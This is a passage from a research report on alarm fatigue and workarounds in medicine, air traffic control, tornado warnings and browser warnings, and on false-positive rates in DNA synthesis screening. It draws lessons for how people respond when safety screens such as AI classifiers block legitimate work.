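The software correctly detected a real and dangerous interaction, so these blocks also weren't false positives in the usual sense. But some patients, such as some people with HIV, need both drugs anyway, so the trial is mainly about in-scope blocks. A quicker way of getting an exception might have prevented the four delays, but more accurate detection of the drug pair wouldn't have.

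Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops only when there is no alternative. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* gives the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. (CPOE, or computerised physician order entry, is the software clinicians use to write prescriptions.) Strom and Schinnar add that hospitals should test such safeguards as rigorously as new drugs, because even a well-meant and plausible safeguard can do harm.

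*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, assessed 69 studies and found that most fell short of its quality criteria. Only 13 were randomised trials, and only two of those concealed in advance which group the next participant would join. The other 56 compared prescribing before and after a change, and just 12 of them allowed for seasonal differences.

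### Controllers, tornadoes and browser warnings

Air traffic control provides the best field evidence against a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts lead people to neglect true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. The alerts were false 47% of the time. The study found no sign that controllers at facilities with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones, reacted later or let more aircraft get too close. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert went off.

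That last finding makes the result less surprising, because a controller who is already watching two aircraft on radar doesn't depend on the alert and risks little by distrusting it. The result also comes from alerts that were right about half the time, and other systems are right much less often. Expert reviewers in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. Such alerts would have little credibility, but they came less than once a day, so they would add little work.

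Some ways of measuring false alerts can also hide neglect. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en route control were nuisance alerts. The estimates relied partly on how often and when controllers responded. A true alert that a controller ignored could therefore be counted as a nuisance alert, so the method can't show whether nuisance alerts lead to neglect.

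A study of tornado warnings found the opposite. In their 2009 article *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to see whether otherwise similar tornadoes did more harm in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. This evidence is unusually direct because it counts casualties instead of responses to an alarm, but places with many false warnings may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

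It is less clear how false warnings would cause these deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues studied how people respond to warnings in their 2015 paper, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. Residents of counties with more false warnings were less likely to take protective action, as the cry-wolf theory predicts. But a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict the rate its residents perceived, and people disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. If people do learn from false warnings, they apparently do so without knowing accurately how often they occur.

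In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing sites. They clicked through more of the warnings about a site's security certificate, about a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured but harmless site, so the higher figures are compatible with a cry-wolf effect. However, the gap between the browsers shows that design also matters a great deal. The study didn't vary the rate of false warnings, so it can't separate their effect from that of design.

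Operators sometimes go further and turn an alarm off. Ugarov (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, cites the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Someone had switched off its general alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew at night, which Ugarov writes possibly increased the death toll. This single case can't show how often false alarms lead people to disable a safeguard.

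### Why the results differ

The ability to check alerts explains much of the difference between the laboratory and control-room results. Controllers can compare an alert with their radar screen, while Manzey's first group had nothing to compare theirs with. A family under a tornado warning can sometimes check by looking out of the window, but at night or in heavy rain they may see nothing until it is too late to take shelter.

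The consequences of ignoring a warning also affect how people respond, but high stakes do not always prevent a cry-wolf effect. The tornado studies found one even though ignoring a tornado can be fatal. A likely reason is that each household judges its own risk. During most of the years that Simmons and Sutter studied, a warning covered a whole county, so even when the warning was correct, nothing happened to most of the people who heard it. Residents therefore experienced far more false alarms than the official figures suggest. An air traffic controller, by contrast, is personally responsible for the two aircraft in an alert.

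Controllers and browser users also differ in what they must do to heed a warning. A controller can often resolve a conflict with one instruction to a pilot. A browser user has to give up the page she wanted, while clicking through the warning usually has no visible consequence.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Dixon's students took about a second longer to report a failure, a delay that could matter in a cockpit but would not show up in tornado statistics. The laboratory studies also assigned people to false alarms at random, whereas the studies of controllers and tornadoes compared places that may have differed in other respects. An effect may therefore exist in both settings even if only one kind of study detects it.

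### What carries over to dual-use screening

Employees who review flagged DNA orders most resemble the participants in Manzey's later experiments, since checking is their job. Those experiments suggest that reviewers will keep opening flags even when most are false, but may neglect them when they have too much other work. A company worried about neglect should therefore monitor its reviewers' caseload as closely as its false positive rate.

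Real reviewers may do worse than the participants in these experiments. Checking an alarm in the experiments took seconds and always revealed the truth, whereas a reviewer can spend hours on an order and still be unsure about the customer. She can also do the check badly, which Manzey's participants could not. Manzey's participants also practised with a buzzer that sounded when they were wrong, but a reviewer who clears a dangerous order may never find out. The least reliable alarms in those experiments were right 10% of the time, about a hundred times as often as flags from the illustrative screen with a 1% false positive rate. No participant in these studies worked with alarms that unreliable for months.

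The drug trial is the best guide to how researchers will respond when an AI classifier blocks them. It suggests that a block changes what most people do, at least at first, and that some legitimate work will suffer even when the provider offers exceptions. Clinicians rarely used the pneumonia option, which is mild evidence that professionals won't lie whenever a false reason would lift a block. But they were entering that reason in a patient's record at their own workplace, and an anonymous chatbot user risks much less by lying.

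Clinicians also couldn't take a hospital patient's prescription to a rival hospital's software, so the trial probably understates how often chatbot users switch to a rival. But a three-day delay is much more dangerous for a critically ill patient than for most research projects, so the ethics board's reason for stopping the trial applies less strongly to research.

The trial's measure of success would mislead an AI provider even more. If the provider counts every user who stops asking after a block as a success, it will include attackers who gave up, but also toxicologists who abandoned legitimate work or got their answers from a competitor. Strom's team found its four patients by reviewing medical records every month. An AI provider has no such records of what people do after they leave, so it would have to follow up with users to find out.

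## Hospital records of alarms, overrides and workarounds

Alarm experiments are short, but hospital nurses work for years with monitors whose alarms are mostly false or unimportant, and a patient may die if they miss a real one. If frequent false flags lead people to neglect a safeguard, that neglect should be visible in hospitals. Hospital staff do leave many alarms unanswered, dismiss most drug warnings and bypass some checks. It is much less certain that false alarms cause this behavior, or that it usually harms patients.

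### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm if a measurement stays outside its set limits for a few seconds, if the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or if the equipment has a fault, such as a loose electrode. Alarms for the most dangerous rhythms keep sounding until someone silences them. A patient can set off one of these alarms by brushing their teeth, because the movement makes the signal resemble a dangerous rhythm.

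For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for a month. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

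Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal at most of the electrodes, accounted for 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, nearly 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

A false alarm misreports the patient's condition. Other alarms are accurate but *non-actionable*, meaning that staff don't need to do anything. A DNA screen's flag on a housekeeping gene from a regulated bacterium is similar. Better detection can remove false alarms, but only different settings or rules can remove non-actionable ones. One of the San Francisco patients had a persistently irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the monitor's limit was 130. Nobody raised it, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

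Some non-actionable alarms are left over from abandoned treatments. The most common alarm in San Francisco, with 854,901 instances, was for premature heartbeats. Doctors used to treat these with drugs, until a trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The hospital had turned off the sound for these alarms, but the monitors still displayed them.

Other alarms are hard to remove safely. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected it automatically. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored all 168 alarms would have been right 93% of the time but missed all 12 emergencies.

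Brief alarms are still common. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

### Response times after many alarms

The most direct hospital evidence comes from video recordings analyzed in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015). The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Only 12.9% of alarms about a child's condition were actionable in intensive care, and only 1.0% on an ordinary ward. The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through a window or door, and compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child's equipment in the previous two hours.

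| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | Ward, modelled response time | Ward, time to answer half of alarms | Ward, time to answer 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

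In a statistical model fitted to the observed response times, times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the observed ward data, nurses who had heard 80 or more non-actionable alarms answered half of the next ones slightly sooner than nurses who had heard few, but left others for around an hour. That looks more like sorting alarms by importance than a general loss of attention, although the busiest ward group contained only 58 alarms.

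The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse whose patient has just set off 80 alarms may respond slowly to the next one because the nurse is busy with another child or has found that a loose sensor is the cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, notes that intensive care nurses often look after several monitored patients and have to choose between simultaneous alarms.

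Bonafide's team then ran a larger study of 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), response times varied with how long the nurse had been working, how ill the child was, how many patients the nurse had, and physical and mental fatigue. The first study did not adjust for any of these factors, so they may account for some of the association it found.

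Nurses in the larger study were also good at telling which alarms mattered. They took about a minute on average to reach the 50 critical alarms, while half of all alarms took 10.4 minutes or more, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Slow responses endangered none of the children, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct". However, 50 critical alarms are too few to rule out occasional serious harm. Even if the alarms were independent of each other, seeing no harm in 50 is compatible with harm in up to about 6% of such cases.

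The nurses responded more slowly towards the end of the working day and when they had what HealthDay calls "chronic alarm fatigue". The slowdown late in the day could be the cumulative effect of alarms or ordinary tiredness from a long shift. HealthDay also reports that response times doubled, on average, when parents were in the room. This delay probably has nothing to do with fatigue, because a nurse may reasonably expect a parent to call for help if something looks wrong.

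In a Dutch study, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) monitored ten newborns in private intensive care rooms for 2,369 hours. The equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. This low rate excludes alarms that sounded while a nurse was already there, so it may not show how nurses responded overall.

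The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm six, so most had stopped before a nurse could have walked to the room. In an accompanying survey of 56 nurses, most said they looked at their handheld device straight away and used other information, such as the baby's medical history, to decide whether to go. The camera in the baby's room records no response when a nurse checks her device and decides not to go, even though she hasn't ignored the alarm.

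The nurses' choices followed the babies' condition. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds of alarm. They were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. Nurses were also less likely to respond to babies with chronic lung disease and more likely to respond to those with acute illnesses such as blood infections. Of the two babies with the most alarms, one had 1,573 and chronic lung disease, and the other had 1,284 and no chronic lung disease. After adjustment for the type and length of alarm, nurses were much less likely than average to respond to the first but more likely than average to respond to the second. With only ten babies, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the number of alarms alone does not determine how nurses respond.

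Newer figures from emergency departments suggest that frequent alarms have a small effect. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour delayed the response to a high-severity alarm by one second, while only about five extra alarms an hour delayed the response to a low-severity one by the same amount. The busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship is linear, doubling that rate would delay responses to high-severity alarms by about a second and to low-severity ones by about 25 seconds.

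Drew and colleagues point out that staff can silence some alarms from a central station, so confirming an alarm doesn't mean they have seen the patient. But their response to serious alarms barely worsened, which suggests that constant alarms didn't make them less attentive in general.

### Overridden drug alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override 49% to 96% of the alerts their software shows them. Its own study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the 326,203 alerts about dangerous drug combinations and allergies.

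Clinicians can have a high override rate and still be paying attention. About a third of the drug alerts a clinician saw were repeats, which Ancker and colleagues defined as the same alert for the same patient within a year. If a doctor has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together, she learns nothing new from a second warning when she renews the prescription. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. Some probably didn't read the repeats, but in many cases they would have made the same decision if they had.

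Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which too many alerts and too much complex work leave clinicians unable to pick out the useful warnings. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

The results for reminders supported the overload explanation. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats with a 10% lower rate. For example, suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, she would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The extra reminder would add work without increasing the number she acts on, much as the compliance budget theory predicts. However, these figures compare different clinicians, so they don't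 prove that giving one clinician more reminders would have this effect.

There was little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six new reminders started with a high acceptance rate that then fell. It was for flu vaccinations, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study in which doctors received alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation may therefore depend on the kind of alert, but six reminders are too few to be sure.

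Ancker and colleagues found no detectable effect of workload, but they measured it by counting each clinician's patients and visits per year. Annual totals would not show the short periods when a clinician with an average yearly workload is too rushed to read a warning, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments in which extra tasks led people to ignore alarms.

The researchers also couldn't tell which overrides were mistakes, because there were more than a million alerts and they didn't review them by hand. They note that many overrides are clinically appropriate because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks. If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a 90% override rate could mean that clinicians are ignoring alerts indiscriminately or that they are making almost no mistakes.

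More recent work has not solved this problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, calls alert fatigue the central challenge for these systems. It describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than ten, but the nurses rated their own vigilance, and only at one point in time. The review also includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue, so those rates can't also be evidence that fatigue causes overrides.

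Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued can be misleading too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff told interviewers that they quickly dismissed badly timed alerts, such as those that appear when they open a patient's record for another purpose. But some reported less fatigue from alerts that were hardly ever useful, which one attributed to staff not relying on them. A hospital that tracked only how fatigued its staff felt might therefore see an improvement when staff had stopped relying on the alerts.

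### What nurses say about silencing alarms

Silencing or disabling an alarm is more serious than answering it slowly, because it can hide the next emergency from everyone. Most evidence of how often staff do this comes from questionnaires.

Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015) surveyed all 39 nurses in an American transplant and cardiac unit for *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*. They found that 98% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and cause caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately. In a 2011 national survey of healthcare staff, 78% of about 4,100 respondents agreed with the same statement. The statement combines two claims and refers to caregivers in general, so a nurse who distrusts alarms but has never disabled one could agree with it. The 39 nurses had also been using new and unpopular monitors for only two and a half months.

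Nurses give lower figures when asked about their own behaviour, although these vary with the wording. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues surveyed 400 Polish intensive care nurses for *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (2023). Of these, 9.5% said that they always or usually turned alarms down at the start of a shift, and 22.7% said that repeated alarms made them indifferent. Ali and Alharbi surveyed 216 nurses at two Saudi hospitals for *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) and found that 65.7% deactivated or muted persistent alarms. Turning alarms down before knowing what will happen on the shift is clearly risky. Muting a persistent alarm may be sensible if the nurse has just checked the patient, but the Saudi figure doesn't separate sensible muting from risky muting.

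Ali and Alharbi also found that nurses who reported a larger share of non-actionable alarms scored higher on a fatigue questionnaire. The average score was 27.6 among nurses who put that share below 30% and 35.4 among those who put it above 70%. But the nurses reported both their fatigue and the share of non-actionable alarms, and a nurse who is fed up with alarms may well overestimate that share. In the Polish survey, training, shift length and type of unit together explained only 6% of the variation in fatigue scores. That survey didn't record how many alarms each nurse heard, so it can't show whether differences in alarm numbers explain the rest.

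In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers classed 61.1% of intensive care nurses' responses to alarms as ineffective before a training programme. This category covered responding late, ignoring the alarm, and silencing or deactivating it without looking for the cause. These observations make it harder to dismiss the surveys as mere complaints, but the figure combines late responses with deliberately disabling an alarm, which is a far more serious failure.

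Hospitals sometimes disable alarms as a matter of policy. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In a few projects, staff turned the alarms off or did without them because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't cope with the number. This is good evidence that unwanted alarms can lead an organisation to give up part of a safeguard. Whether patients lost any protection depends on how many real emergencies those alarms would have caught in time.

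### Workarounds to barcode checks

The best-documented case of hospital staff bypassing a safeguard involves barcode scanning. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are all correct.

*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* recounts that in 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues described 15 types of workaround to these barcode systems and traced them to 31 causes. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them around together. A nurse who scans a barcode on a cart gets the computer's approval without scanning the patient's wristband, so the check no longer protects the patient, but the hospital's records still show it as completed.

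Later research describes mostly practical causes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of interview and observation studies, lists drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, device and network problems, inflexible software, and interruptions. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (2013), a broader review, describes nurses who skipped the wristband check because it took too long.

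A barcode that won't scan has much the same effect as a false positive. The nurse has the right drug and the right patient, but the system doesn't confirm the match. She still has to treat the patient, so she finds another way, and a workaround she invented for damaged wristbands can easily become routine. Slow or inflexible software also tempts nurses to use workarounds, even without a false flag. Koppel's work is therefore stronger evidence for the general claim that burdensome safeguards produce workarounds than for the narrower claim that false flags do.

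Barcode checks are also more relevant than monitor alarms to people whose own work is screened, because the computer checks what the nurse is about to do and can interfere with it. A doctor who receives a drug alert is in a similar position, except that the software usually lets her dismiss it with a click. A researcher whose question a chatbot has blocked is more like a nurse scanning a barcode than one listening for alarms.

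It is hard to show that workarounds cause harm. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) describes how a Dutch team observed nurses in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016, without revealing exactly what they were looking for, and used the data to study what makes workarounds more likely. Disguised observation is better than a questionnaire here because few nurses will readily admit to using workarounds. The team also set out to compare medication errors with and without workarounds. That comparison needs care because a rushed nurse is probably more likely both to take a shortcut and to pick up the wrong drug.

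### Deaths after missed alarms

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert about alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reports that American hospitals recorded 98 incidents between January 2009 and June 2012 in which staff responded wrongly or too late to an alarm, and that the patient died in 80 of them. Bonafide and colleagues write that the Joint Commission named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in such events.

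Unlike override rates and surveys, these reports prove that patients die after staff miss alarms, but they can't show how often. Reporting is largely voluntary, so the true number of deaths is probably higher, and nobody knows how many alarms staff handled correctly in the same period. The reports also leave out patients who survived because a sensitive monitor caught something early. To judge whether less sensitive settings would save lives, a hospital needs to know both how many patients die after missed alarms and how many survive because of early detection.

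Such reports also do not reliably establish why staff missed an alarm. In a widely publicised case from 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the alarms may also have been inaudible to staff. In the 2011 national survey, 29% of respondents said that staff had frequently missed alarms because they couldn't hear them.

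Staff may also hear an alarm without knowing what it means. In *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020) cite research in which intensive care nurses could identify only 9 to 14 of the 23 alarms in their unit. More distinctive sounds would help staff tell alarms apart, even if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

A better investigation would compare each missed alarm with similar alarms that staff answered in time, on the same unit with similar staffing. If the missed alarms followed hours of false alarms more often than the answered ones did, that would be good reason to blame the false alarms for the deaths. Monitors already store the necessary alarm records, as the San Francisco study showed, so hospitals could do this without filming anyone.

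## What DNA synthesis companies' screening records show

No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the evidence about DNA screening comes from orders, not attacks. Order records show how often screening flags legitimate work, and companies have described what the flags cost them. There is much less evidence that false flags make companies screen less or drive customers to other suppliers. The clearest effect is on the rules. Worry about false flags is probably one reason US guidance left short pieces of DNA unscreened for more than a decade.

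### From order to shipment

The university group in the opening example wants part of a virus's surface protein for a diagnostic test. Before the company accepts the group as a customer, an employee may look at its publications and institution and search sanctions lists for its members' names. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes these as the usual checks.

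Software then compares the order with a database of sequences of concern. Under the 2024 US framework, companies were to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a trade group with a voluntary screening protocol, use a shared database of regulated pathogens. If nothing matches, the company makes and ships the DNA.

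If something matches, an expert has to decide whether the match matters. Diggans and Leproust (2019) write in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that interpreting matches generally takes a PhD in bioinformatics. Both worked at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company and IGSC member. When the expert can't dismiss the match, the company screens the customer more closely, sometimes by asking the local biosafety officer whether the laboratory has permission to work with the organism. In guidance summarised in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the US health department asks companies to verify everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and to keep a record of the transfer.

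The company then releases the order or refuses it. The IGSC protocol allows members to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. Members may not supply any customer with a sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus. They also warn each other about orders that cause significant concern, so that a customer refused by one company can't simply order from another.

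### Why harmless sequences match

Most false flags on DNA sequences are not chance matches. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible 30-letter stretches. If a database held, for illustration, a billion dangerous 30-letter stretches, a random one would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any of them.

Harmless sequences match dangerous ones because they share ancestry. The housekeeping genes mentioned earlier are one example. Influenza is even harder to screen, because most circulating strains share many short stretches with the 1918 pandemic strain, and very few mutations separate the harmless strains from the hazardous ones. Shortening the match length produces more false matches, because two related genes that differ somewhere in every 200 letters may still share 30 letters in a row.

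Standard laboratory parts that come from viruses also produce matches. For example, biologists use a stretch of DNA from cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, to switch on genes they have inserted into cells. This DNA can't cause an infection, but it will match the viral genome in a literal comparison.

Broad lists also produce flags. Regulators list organisms, but Diggans and Leproust point out that such a list is only a proxy for whether a sequence could do significant harm. It is a better proxy for some organisms than for others. The poison ricin is a single protein, so an order for its gene deserves a close look. The bacterium that causes tularemia may need hundreds of genes to make anyone ill, so an order for one of them is weak evidence of danger.

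### SecureDNA's 150,000 sequences

The most detailed figures come from SecureDNA, a free screening system that looks for exact matches as short as 30 letters. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes the developers' test of SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. These totaled 67 million base pairs (letters of double-stranded DNA), of which 61 million were for biological research and 6 million stored digital data.

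The system gives one of three answers: accept, alert or deny. An alert notifies the company but lets the order through.

| What the sequence matched | System's answer | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accept | 96% |
| Only stretches also found in harmless organisms, which the developers had removed from the working database | Accept | 2.6% |
| A common laboratory part | Alert | 0.45% |
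| An unregulated virus that can spread between people | Alert | about 0.31% |
| A regulated microbe's gene that can't make a harmless strain toxic | Alert | about 0.13% |
| A gene that can make a harmless microbe toxic | Deny | about 0.04% |
| A regulated virus or potential pandemic virus | Deny | about 0.21% |
| A close relative of such a virus | Deny | about 0.15% |

These percentages come from the paper's text. The last five rows are its breakdown of hazard matches multiplied by 0.86%, the share of sequences with a match. A chart in the paper instead gives 0.91% flagged and 0.41% denied. Its flagged group evidently includes the common laboratory parts, and counting those parts brings the text's figures to about 0.9% alerts and 0.4% denials as well.

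The second row of the table shows how much the choice of database matters. Two-thirds of the sequences with any match matched only stretches that harmless organisms share. If the developers had left those stretches in, the system would have flagged about 4% of sequences instead of 1.3%.

The developers report "zero random false alarms" because the system flagged none of the data-storage DNA and every sequence it denied was closely related to the hazard it had matched. The data-storage result is reassuring but unsurprising, since 6 million random letters would produce about 0.005 chance matches with the illustrative database of a billion stretches.

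The claim about denials depends on what counts as an error. Relatives of the listed viruses made up 18 of every 47 denials, or roughly 230 sequences. The developers count these denials as correct. They argue that nearly all of the relatives cause disease in people or animals, and that a laboratory working with them should already have permission from a biosafety authority. That policy is defensible, but under one that covers only the listed viruses, these denials would be false positives.

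Judged by customers' intent, every flag was probably false, because companies had already made all of these sequences, presumably for legitimate customers. Depending on what counts as an error, the same data support a false positive rate of zero, about 0.15% (counting only the denied relatives) or about 1.3% (counting every alert and denial). A supplier that quotes one of these rates should say what it counts as an error.

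The review burden is small even on the strictest count. Many of the denials seem to have come from single customers ordering many variants of one gene, so the developers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be initially denied. If each took two hours to review, 25 full-time reviewers could handle them all. If companies also reviewed every alert, they might need about 80 reviewers.

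SecureDNA's own developers decided which matches were justified, which weakens the study as evidence about safety. Also, nobody planted dangerous orders among the 150,000, so these figures can't be used to tell whether removing shared stretches made the system miss anything. The developers tested that separately with controlled and disguised sequences.

### Guaranteeing a low miss rate

SecureDNA looks for known hazards and predicted variants of them. A screen that must also catch unfamiliar hazards can produce far more false flags, as *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) showed with 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database.

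Hasan used a statistical method called conformal risk control, which sets a screen's threshold so that its expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. It does this by trying the screen on a calibration set of known toxins. If the set contains n toxins and the screen misses m of them, the threshold is acceptable when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest tolerable miss rate. Hasan chose 5% and had about 55 calibration toxins, so the screen could miss only one. To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, he would have needed at least 999 toxins and no misses at all.

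He then repeated the test ten times, each time leaving one biological family of toxins, such as those of a group of snakes or spiders, out of the screen's reference list. A screen that only measured similarity to the remaining toxins flagged every harmless protein in all ten tests. This happened because the formula has to lower the threshold if even two of the calibration toxins look no more like the reference toxins than harmless proteins do, and the screen then flags everything.

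Hasan got much better results by also using a description of each protein. Five language models estimated the protein's hazard from the description, and another program compared the description with those of known toxins. The combined screen missed no toxins and flagged one harmless protein, in the test that hid the sea anemone family.

Real orders probably won't produce the same results, because customers send sequences, and an attacker is unlikely to attach an accurate description of a toxin. The comparison also overstates the combined screen's advantage, because Hasan deliberately used a crude measure of similarity, and commercial tools are better. The guarantee assumes that new toxins resemble the calibration set. When Hasan allowed for the difference between families, the certified maximum miss rate rose from 5% to between 24% and 49%.

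A company that screens orders by their similarity to known hazards can keep its false flags low because it accepts that it will miss some unfamiliar ones. This tradeoff matters for policy because NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble anything in any database. If passing required a near-perfect detection rate, a company with a similarity-based tool might have to flag a large share of its orders.

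### What the flags cost

In Twist's 2019 account, Diggans and Leproust describe two kinds of screening work that later discussions often merge. The first is vetting new customers. They write that commercial customer-screening products still required a great deal of manual review of false positives, which "create a floor" on how far a company could reduce this labour. These were flags on people, presumably including customers whose names resembled one on a sanctions list, so better DNA databases would not reduce them. The second is interpreting sequence matches, which takes experts' time and where Diggans and Leproust also complain of a high false positive rate.

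Both costs take up a growing share of the price of DNA as it gets cheaper, because large-scale production lowers the price of each letter but not the cost of reviewing a flag. Diggans and Leproust give no amounts, and their employer would benefit if its competitors had to screen too, but their reasoning is sound.

Since then, the cost of the software has fallen to almost nothing. SecureDNA's developers ran a prototype that could screen ten billion base pairs a year on servers costing about $8,000 a year. IFP writes that no company in 2026 can credibly call sequence screening too expensive, and that the remaining cost comes from checking customers. It cites a study that found a human check cost $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 with AI assistance.

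Software costs don't include the time of the experts who review flagged sequences, which depends on how many the software flags. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a year, each for a single gene, and spends two hours on each flag. If it flags 5% of orders, the industry figure given earlier, review takes 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Review would take about 260 hours at SecureDNA's combined rate for alerts and denials, and about 80 hours at its rate for denials alone. Savings of this size could matter to a company with five employees, though they would hardly matter to one as large as Twist.

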